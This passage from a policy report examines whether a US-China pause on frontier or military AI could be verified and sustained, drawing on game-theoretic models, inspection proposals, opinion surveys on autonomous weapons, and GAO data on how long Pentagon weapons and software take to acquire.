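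Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4, so better information might have slowed the build-up. But the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed how close the two countries were and led President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations.

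One extension is closer to military AI, where the loser of a race may also field dangerous systems. It assumes that both states' precautions matter equally, instead of only the winner's. Each state then gets less of the benefit from its own caution, which can halve the level of safety they choose when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are unknown. The results are more encouraging for moderately hostile rivals in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, because the one behind does not use the technology unless it catches up.

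Inspectors who only count equipment would reveal less about how close the rivals are than inspectors who test each side's best system. That may be a reason to prefer counting equipment if the pause looks likely to fail.

### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause work on the most capable AI from 2035 to 2040. Gan asks how long such a pause could last. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means adopting methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

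If the leader stops, the follower therefore slows down as it gets closer, because it has less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. The full model also starts at 12 months.

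During a pause that both sides observe, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. It needs 8.61 months to catch up, while a follower that starts after two years needs 5.74. Anyone comparing the countries' declared AI systems would see the same gap throughout.

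With less time to respond, the leader needs to discover cheating faster. Gan assumes that evidence arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach the necessary 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w. When w is 12, the minimum is about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. When w is 6, the minimum rate doubles.

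Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoff from a mutual pause (2.5) and from a race (1.0). They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to sustain the pause only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

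| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost | Better than racing, at 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation also lasts longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it. Gan illustrates this by taking a 32 per cent cut in risk from a simulation and applying it to the 10 per cent risk assumed for a mutual pause, lowering it to 6.8 per cent. The pause is then worth 2.6 to each country, and they can sustain it until month 25.5. But if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

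Rivals that are more alike have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. At the original monitoring cost, the pause could therefore never begin.

Gan chose the payoffs and most of the parameters for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates depend heavily on these values. The underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75 per cent, much higher than the risks in the payoff table. At that risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation becomes possible only from month 6.1, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and ends at month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, cooperation ends almost immediately.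 The dates are less reliable than the direction of the effect, which is that the time to respond shrinks as long as computing power grows and nothing else improves.

Deterrence also offers only limited protection. At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. Both countries could still race if each expects the other to cheat.

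The model concerns the development of frontier AI, not the fielding of AI by armed forces. A ministry that delays only fielding may already have a working system, so it could break its promise within weeks. By Gan's formula, a one-month window would require twelve times as much monitoring as a twelve-month one. However, a rival with its own unfielded system could respond just as quickly. A few weeks' head start would matter little in peacetime, but it could matter a great deal at the start of a war, when a pause on fielding would probably be hardest to keep.

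### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer may be able to spread one training run over many sites.

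Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it to check the register's accuracy. If the register accounts for nearly all the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden training run. But the inspectors would need a computing site that both countries trust not to leak their secrets, which would be difficult to build. Scher and Thiergart expect most of their methods to need years of research first.

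Even if they all worked, they would reveal little about a weapon. A targeting model may be small enough to run on a chip inside a drone, and the armed forces may have trained it before the pause or adapted a commercial one. Because software can change without outward sign, an owner could remove a forbidden autonomous mode before an inspection and reinstall it the next day. Inspectors would need to examine the code in many drones and keep checking that it hadn't changed.

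Some chips have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that could help inspectors confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined state. A drone in its owner's hangar would probably be harder to secure than a data centre under constant watch.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States may refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a workable agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. In their model, one state may secretly try to build a weapon while another watches for it. The chance that an attempt is discovered in a given period is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that it succeeds and becomes obvious, and τ is the chance that the other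 state detects it otherwise. If λ is 10 per cent and inspections raise τ from 20 to 60 per cent, the chance of discovery rises from 28 to 64 per cent.

The same inspections may show where the inspected state is vulnerable. If the findings shift the balance of power far enough, the inspecting state will break the agreement to exploit its advantage. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq, for example, obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

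This problem seems likely to be severe for military AI. An inspector who tests a targeting model learns what it recognises and when it fails, which could help the inspector's country design decoys. Gan's monitoring costs leave out such losses. If lost secrets added 0.2 to each country's inspection costs, the critical value in Gan's example would rise to about 8 months, and cooperation would end around month 15.

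Some kinds of military AI are worse candidates for a pause than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each is used. Missiles are distinctive and have few uses, so they are relatively easy to control. Military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell from civilian ones, but the technology has few enough uses that states have accepted intrusive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons look like civilian products and have many uses, which puts them in what they call a "dead zone", where agreements have almost always failed. Office software and decision aids probably belong there too. Checking a pause on one specialised system, such as an autonomous boat that hunts submarines, would expose fewer other secrets.

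Domestic politics can also affect what states accept. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. A new government may therefore make a new agreement possible, though it may also threaten an old one.

### Working with imperfect checks

Several weak checks may together be enough. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protections are likely to be effective, and these can cover many kinds of violation. If intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers each had an independent 12 per cent chance of exposing a breach in time, the combined chance would be about 32 per cent, just enough in Gan's example. But a state that can silence its engineers can probably mislead interviewers too, so the chances would not be independent. Gan also assumes that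 every finding is true and public. A state accused of changing a drone's software could deny it, and its accuser might have to expose a spy to prove the charge.

Managed access lets inspectors check a particular fact while the owner conceals the rest. For example, inspectors could limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Each group could still run a finished model, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. For weapons, they might watch a trial in which an operator withholds approval, to see whether a drone attacks anyway. The code would stay secret, but the trial would show only how that drone behaved that day.

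Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out their own policies. In the meantime they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Two defence ministries might explain their testing procedures to each other or give notice of large exercises with autonomous weapons. This would reduce misunderstandings but would not commit either ministry to delaying military AI.

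A pause could instead limit hardware or conduct that outsiders can see. States might cap the number of launchers for drone swarms, or keep uncrewed warships a set distance from each other's coasts. Satellites and patrols could check much of this without examining any software, and a secret software update would do less damage if the weapons were few or far away. But such limits would also restrict weapons under full human control, which armed forces will be reluctant to give up. The limits also wouldn't affect decision aids, since a program that recommends targets can run on ordinary office computers.

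## Experiments and surveys: do publics and officers support restraint?

A government's own voters might hold it to a delay even where inspectors can see little. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment. In theory, the prospect of this loss discourages leaders from breaking their commitments, provided that voters would notice and care. Researchers measure audience costs by giving randomly chosen groups slightly different stories about a president and comparing the groups' approval rates.

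### What a broken promise costs a president

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) produced the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to send troops but never did. According to Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) in *Backing Out or Backing In*, the empty threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points, and 72 per cent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another.

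A government that delays a weapon promises not to act, which is the reverse of a threat. Levy and colleagues reused Tomz's scenario but added a president who promised to stay out of the conflict and then intervened. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and divided them into six groups of about 370.

| What the president said first | What the president then did | Did the president cite new information? | Approval |
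|---|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |
| We will send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| We will send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| We will send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |

Levy and colleagues measure the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who ended up taking the same action. On that measure, an empty threat lowers approval by 22 points (51 minus 29) and a broken promise to stay out lowers it by 12 (53 minus 41). With groups of this size, the second figure could be anywhere from 4 to 19. A leader considering ending a delay would instead compare keeping the promise with breaking it. Approval was 51 per cent for presidents who kept it and 41 for those who broke it. Among presidents who broke it, citing new information removed the whole penalty, returning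 approval to 51.

As an explanation, respondents read only that the president had received information suggesting that involvement was in American interests, and that military experts agreed. In a follow-up survey, each claim reduced the penalty by itself, the information slightly more than the experts' agreement. A defence ministry that wanted to end a delay could usually produce both new information, such as a report that a rival was about to field a similar system, and experts who agreed. Levendusky and Horowitz had tested the same explanation in 2012, but only for threats. Levy and colleagues report that in that study, 39 per cent approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33 per cent for one who had never become involved, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

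Respondents may have been lenient about the broken promise because they understood "stay out" as "stay out for now", since the president attached no conditions to it. They were also 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new after a broken promise than after an empty threat. If that explains their leniency, the public should judge a leader more harshly for breaking a promise with stated conditions, such as no fielding until a system passes a named test, than for breaking a vague one. The experiment did not include such a promise.

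Voters' reactions to a broken promise also depend on their views of the policy itself. In a survey experiment on trade agreements, Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, found that news of a leader breaking an agreement mainly moved people who had no opinion on trade restrictions, and had little effect on those who already favoured or opposed them. Someone who wants the army to have armed drones would therefore probably forgive a leader who bought them before a promised delay was over. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents can also change the size of the penalty through rhetoric alone. That gives a leader who wants to keep a promise an easy way to increase the penalty for breaking it, but it may also help a leader who is looking for a way out.

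Levy and colleagues did not test the most important case for a ten-year delay, in which a new leader breaks a predecessor's promise. In every version of their story, the same president made the statement and then kept or broke it. A successor who had campaigned against the delay would be acting consistently by ending it. Voters also hear when their country sends troops abroad, but a targeting aid can enter service without anyone outside the ministry knowing.

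### Opinion on autonomous weapons

Whether voters would object to ending a delay depends partly on whether they wanted the delay. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to check a claim by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch that the idea of "killer robots" revolted the public. Most respondents opposed such weapons, and those who were unsure leaned towards precaution, as Carpenter recounts in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016).

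Michael Horowitz then repeated a version of the question and varied the circumstances. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that support for the weapons was 41 per cent when the text described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 per cent when it described them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. Support also rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them. Carpenter objected that this design prompts people to think about the weapons' usefulness and leaves out the moral case against them. Horowitz defended the design in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure the public's conscience, but it matters less for predicting whether a delay would last, because a government that wanted to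 end one would also talk about soldiers' lives and rivals' weapons.

Later polls also show the effect of rivals. In August 2018, 45 per cent of 2,000 American internet users told Brookings (2018) that the United States should develop AI weapons if its adversaries already were, and 25 per cent said it should not. When Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in 2025, 39 per cent at first supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, according to Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. The share strongly in favour rose by 13 points to 25 per cent, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports. Other nations are working on such weapons, so the second set of answers is probably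 the better guide to how voters would react.

If the United States had promised to wait alone, many voters would apparently accept ending the delay once a rival went ahead. In a mutual pause, the same attitude could help by making the threat to restart more believable.

Americans also seem to support restraint more when it binds everyone. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before asking for their view. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give enemies an advantage. Even so, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work towards a treaty.

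### Polls taken during the Anthropic dispute

Pollsters returned to the subject in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a 25 February survey of 1,976 adults that came close to asking about delay. Forty-nine per cent wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21 per cent wanted it to develop and deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even research. Three-quarters said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. That is a reason for delay rather than a permanent ban, but the published results don't show how long people would wait or what evidence would satisfy them.

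Larger majorities want a human to approve each use of lethal force, though their size depends on the wording of the question. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in March, 93 per cent said a human should make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, and 7 per cent would leave it to AI. ITIF's figure was 79 per cent. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which offered "not sure" as an answer, 73 per cent supported requiring human approval and 15 per cent were unsure.

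A government could satisfy all these people by requiring a human to approve each strike, but this would delay very little because the rule allows every targeting aid now in use. Opinion on those aids is more divided. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. Among adults born from 1997 onwards, 69 per cent were opposed, while those born before 1946 were in favour by 47 per cent to 32. If the young keep their views, a delay could become more popular over ten years as they replace older voters.

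In ITIF's survey, 81 per cent of each party supported human approval, but the parties divide sharply when a question names the two sides of the dispute. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 78 per cent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 per cent of Republicans with Defense Secretary Hegseth. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) shows a similar split, with Democrats favouring letting AI companies restrict military use by 64 to 10 per cent and Republicans opposing it by 47 to 24. If one president's delay divided the parties in the same way, a successor from the other party would lose few of their own voters by ending it.

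Many voters might not hear about it at all. Even in the week when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, 56 per cent of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 per cent had heard a lot. Respondents also disagreed about whom they trusted most with decisions about AI. Twenty-two per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 per cent the military and 14 per cent AI companies, while a quarter were not sure. A safety board with the power to end a delay would therefore start with slightly more public trust than the Pentagon.

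Support for caution about AI also competes with support for military strength. In a second Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The question did not mention the armed forces. In a survey by the Reagan Foundation (2025), 87 per cent said it was important to them that the American military be the most powerful in the world. Many people must hold both opinions, and a promise to delay military AI would force them to choose between caution and military strength.

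### Other countries

The largest recent survey outside the United States gives limited support to a general delay. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. An offensive weapon would probably have scored lower. Respondents were more favourable to AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack, the decision aids that armed forces already use.

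People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions disliked the autonomous system more than others did, but they were no more hostile to the six uses taken together. Moral objections to killer robots may therefore not help a ministry defend delaying decision aids. Contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected, people who saw AI as risky were slightly more favourable to its military use. They suggest one possible reason is that some people fear AI because it is powerful, and don't want their country to be without it. The survey cannot show which opinion causes which. It also took place in January, before the dispute over Anthropic's models reached its height.

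Why people oppose autonomous weapons affects what kind of promise they would support. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, found that moral conviction is common in American attitudes to these weapons, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion* suggests that attitudes also depend on how accident-prone people believe the weapons are. People who object mainly to mistakes could accept a delay that ends when a system passes its tests, but those who object to machines killing at all would see the end of that delay as a betrayal, however good the test results.

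Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was highest in China. Chinese respondents may answer political questions cautiously. They also cannot vote their leaders out, so a Chinese promise to delay would need some other penalty for breaking it. The audience-cost experiments asked Americans about an American president, so they don't show what that penalty might be.

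### People who have served

The views of people in the armed forces could also affect the public's reaction, since Levy's respondents were more forgiving when they read that military experts agreed with the change of course. Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* reports a 2013 survey in which military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

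The 2026 polls do not repeat that pattern. In the Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters who had served were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of all voters. Ninety per cent of those who had served still wanted a human to make the final decision on a lethal strike. Military families in the Change Research survey sided with Anthropic by 44 to 35, a smaller margin than the 47 to 31 among all voters. Thirteen years of technological progress may have changed some minds, but the questions were different and the military samples were probably small. If one in eight of Fox's respondents had served, their answers would have a margin of error of about nine points.

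Most veterans and soldiers also have no say in when a weapon enters service. The officers who write requirements, run trials and advise ministers have more influence, but a national sample of a thousand voters will include hardly any of them. These officers may be more cautious than the public because they know how systems fail, or less cautious because their careers depend on delivering new systems.

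## How long weapons and military software take to arrive

Armed forces often wait many years for a new weapon, even when no one has promised a delay. If a targeting system takes 12 years to reach the troops, the ministry may get its ten-year delay without making a pledge that a successor could break. Whether it does depends on which systems are slow and what happens to them in the meantime.

### Twelve years to a first capability

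The most detailed figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes, with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Seventy-five are major defence acquisition programmes, a category that generally starts at $1 billion in development costs or $4.5 billion in procurement costs. Another 23 use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that should produce a working prototype or field a system within five years, and the other six have not formally started.

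The major programmes take just over 12 years on average from programme start to initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. Lateness is harder to measure, because a programme can keep its official delivery date while earlier steps slip. Since the previous edition, two programmes had officially pushed that date back by about a year or more. Eight others had kept roughly the same date but postponed a step that must come first, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production. The Navy's Columbia submarine is officially six months late, although the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract.

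The 43 major programmes that have already delivered took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months, and the remaining 15 have either no current delivery date or a secret one. The average for delivered programmes is more reliable, because the other depends on schedules that GAO considers optimistic. The combined average is about 137 months, slightly below GAO's headline figure, so 11 to 12 years is a fair summary.

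### Has delivery become slower?

In May 2019, weapons took an average of 10 years to deliver across 82 programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). By June 2025 the average had risen to about 12 years across 79 programmes, despite a 2020 reform meant to speed up delivery.

Part of the rise may come from changes in what GAO counts. Some programmes large enough to be major ones use the faster middle-tier route, and the law keeps them out of the major category while they do. If the quicker programmes take that route, the average for those that remain goes up. For example, if ten programmes taking five years each had left the 2019 group, leaving 72, the group's average would have risen from 10 years to 10.7 without any weapon arriving later.

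The measured time also depends on when counting starts. When a programme moves from the middle tier to the major category, GAO counts from the start of the middle-tier work. New engines for the B-52 bomber will take 14 years counted that way, but only about seven counted from the move. Older programmes may have done similar early work before their official start, which the 2019 average would not include.

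Any snapshot of current programmes also overrepresents slow ones. If a ministry starts one four-year programme and one 16-year programme every year, the average programme takes 10 years. But at any time the ministry has four of the short ones and 16 of the long ones under way, and those 20 average 13.6 years. The effect on GAO's figures is weaker, because programmes stay on its list for some time after their first delivery. However, some of the most delayed programmes drop out of the average when the Pentagon cancels them. The average also covers only the most expensive programmes and excludes classified ones, which make up a substantial part of military spending. A cheap drone or a secret targeting tool might arrive much sooner.

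Comparing programmes with their own plans avoids most of these problems. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson 2026), which summarises GAO's previous edition, reports that 24 of the 30 major programmes still to deliver had been delayed since their first full estimate. So large American programmes usually take about a decade and finish later than planned, but the evidence that they are getting slower is much weaker.

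### Why large programmes take so long

GAO blames much of the delay on what it calls linear development. The Pentagon fixes a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule before design begins, then works through the stages in order and judges success by compliance with the original plan. Leading companies instead build a basic version, try it with users and change the requirements as they learn. Programmes run the Pentagon's way can take many years to fail. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that the programme was neglecting users' feedback and accumulating unresolved problems.

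Immature technology is another common cause. Engineers rate technologies on a nine-point readiness scale, where 7 roughly means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. GAO treats anything below 7 as immature, except for satellites, where 6 is enough. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the middle tier with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. This may understate the problem, since 11 programmes began without identifying their critical technologies. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme identified its own only seven years after entering the middle tier.

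The middle tier can work when the technology is ready. The F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. But it is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly the route could deliver a new kind of autonomous weapon. Eight programmes now on the route started with immature technologies, and seven of them still have at least one that isn't ready. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at entry or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

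In a December 2025 report, GAO traces delays to the unrealistic assumptions programmes make at the start about how well a weapon will perform. Programme offices often blame testing instead, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals faults that were already there. Skipping the tests would get the weapon to the troops sooner, but with those faults still in it.

Staff shortages add to the wait. In the 2026 assessment, 40 of the 48 programmes that GAO questioned about their methods reported workforce problems. One had lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. Much of this resulted from the government's own decisions, including a hiring freeze and a resignation scheme that included more than 48,000 Pentagon employees, or 6.3 per cent of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. These losses delay safe and unsafe systems alike,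 and may leave fewer experienced people to judge which systems are safe.

The Pentagon began its latest attempt to remove these obstacles in November 2025. Its Acquisition Transformation Strategy would manage related weapons as a group, require technology plans for middle-tier programmes and fit testing to the size and type of each programme. According to the strategy, the Pentagon also lacks a funded way to assemble sensors, networks and weapons from commercial products within 24 months of a request from commanders. In an accompanying memo, the defense secretary calls for less oversight of testing. Some of this could improve safety, particularly the technology plans and earlier feedback from users. But the reform is meant to make acquisition faster, and the 12-year wait will shrink if it succeeds.

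### How AI gets round the queue

Most military AI can avoid a 12-year programme because companies develop the technology for civilian customers, and armed forces buy or adapt the result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. The sample is too small to give an average delivery time, but it shows several ways of avoiding the usual steps.

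Agencies can buy commercial products under simplified rules or use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal federal purchasing regulations. In some cases a company offered an AI tool before the agency had written any requirement for one. A ministry could not delay such a purchase by refusing to approve the requirement, because none would exist yet. Agencies also buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies the system's output continuously. The vendor may replace the underlying model during the contract, and unless the contract says otherwise, no official has to approve a new purchase.

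The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes its 30-day deadline for deploying new models "a primary procurement criterion", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A company that wanted three months to test each model for military use would therefore be at a disadvantage when bidding for contracts. The strategy also calls for monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon's leading AI projects deploy.

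Custom military software has its own faster route, the software acquisition pathway, which replaces long lists of fixed requirements with shorter documents and regular agreements with users. The defense secretary made it the preferred route for weapon software in March 2025. Large programmes have been slow to adopt it. Only three in GAO's 2026 assessment reported using it, up from none the year before, although 51 used modern methods of writing software. Two of the three switched to it after their five years in the middle tier ran out.

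The rules in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026, go further. They apply to almost all Pentagon software, regardless of cost. They direct officials to look for existing or commercial software before paying for anything new, and to build automated systems that test and deliver updates continuously. ExecutiveGov reports that commercial solutions openings, in which companies propose answers to a stated problem, and agreements known as "other transactions" become the default ways to invite bids.

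The instruction also encourages programmers to write code with AI, subject to some safeguards. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) explains that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and put it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Teams must also record which models they used, so that investigators can trace a fault to its origin.

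These safeguards limit how much time AI can save. Suppose programmers spend six weeks writing an update and reviewers spend four weeks checking it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the update still takes 4.6 weeks, four of them for review. Managers who want more speed will then look for ways to shorten the review. The safeguards also apply to how programmers write software and don't limit how autonomous a weapon may be. Before a system that contains AI is deployed, the same part of the armed forces that wants it has to assess its risks and check that it meets performance benchmarks.

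The instruction exempts software developed with research and prototype funds until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. This gap matters for delay because a combat unit could test a prototype for months before anyone decides that the exemption no longer applies.

Updates can also reach weapons the armed forces already own. An article in War on the Rocks argues that crewed aircraft and ships will struggle to benefit from software written quickly by AI unless engineers can test it in isolated parts of the vehicles' computer systems. It also argues that small uncrewed platforms face lighter checks, so their advantage will grow with each round of updates. If that is right, software will change fastest on the drones where armed forces are most tempted to use autonomy.

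### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a Pentagon attempt to field autonomous systems at roughly commercial speed. It was to field "multiple thousands" of uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, and would help offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops.

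*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, is an insiders' account of how Replicator worked. Pentagon offices usually confirm a military need, then approve a requirement, then choose a system. This sequence can take one to two years. Replicator's staff did these jobs in parallel and finished them between late September and December 2023. They chose systems the armed services were already developing, and planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. The first deliveries came in May 2024, nine months after the announcement.

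The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of Replicator systems by the August 2025 deadline, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) much the same. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025), but if "hundreds" is accurate, Replicator delivered less than half of even the lowest reading of its goal. Officials who spoke to MeriTalk called this major progress and said that thousands more were on contract, but the goal was to have the drones in the field.

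Explanations for the shortfall differ. The radio station WJBC, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, mentions software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. Hicks and Sherman emphasise funding problems. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and passed no regular defence budget for 2025. They also say the initiative was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, though they are defending their own work. None of these accounts describes officials holding back a drone because its autonomy was unsafe. Trials may have revealed some of the software failures, in which case testing did delay unreliable systems, but too much of the programme is secret to be sure.

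Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that Replicator was also expected to force the Pentagon to decide sooner which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review. The drones the Pentagon chose include a version of the Altius, so the Pentagon can wait until a later order or update to decide whether to use its autonomous mode.

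Hicks used something close to a commitment device to make the Pentagon hurry. She announced the goal publicly before anyone had chosen the systems, partly to stop opponents inside the department from weakening or delaying it. The initiative continued after a new president from the other party took office. It moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, while a separate task force took over its second phase, on defence against drones, and announced a first purchase in January 2026. Commanders who wanted the drones, companies with contracts and supporters in both parties all had reasons to keep it going. A promise to wait creates no contracts and gives commanders nothing to use, so it would probably have fewer defenders when a new administration takes over.

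The American figures are hard to compare with those of other countries. British reviews of major defence projects focus on cost and planned completion dates, whereas GAO measures the time from programme start to first use. China publishes no comparable audit of its weapon programmes. It has a large advantage in making small drones. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company, had "all but cornered" the commercial market and supplied many of the components. China would therefore be less likely to run into Replicator's manufacturing problems, but its advantage in making drones is little guide to how long its armed forces take to test an AI system or trust it in combat.

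### Does slowness buy time for safety?

The argument that slow procurement already delays military AI has some force for ships, aircraft and large missiles. If a new uncrewed warship takes 11 years to arrive, researchers have that long to find out how its AI might fail and diplomats to agree on limits, without anyone having to keep a promise. Rivals may also find this slowness more credible than a pledge, because the Pentagon has tried and failed for decades to get rid of it.

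However, the delay is only useful if someone uses it to work on safety, and it mostly affects hardware. Over the same 11 years, a drone that receives new software every three months would get 44 updates. A decision aid that runs on office computers needs no new hardware at all. Slow procurement would therefore delay an autonomous warship much more than a targeting program, and rivals could see only the warship being built.

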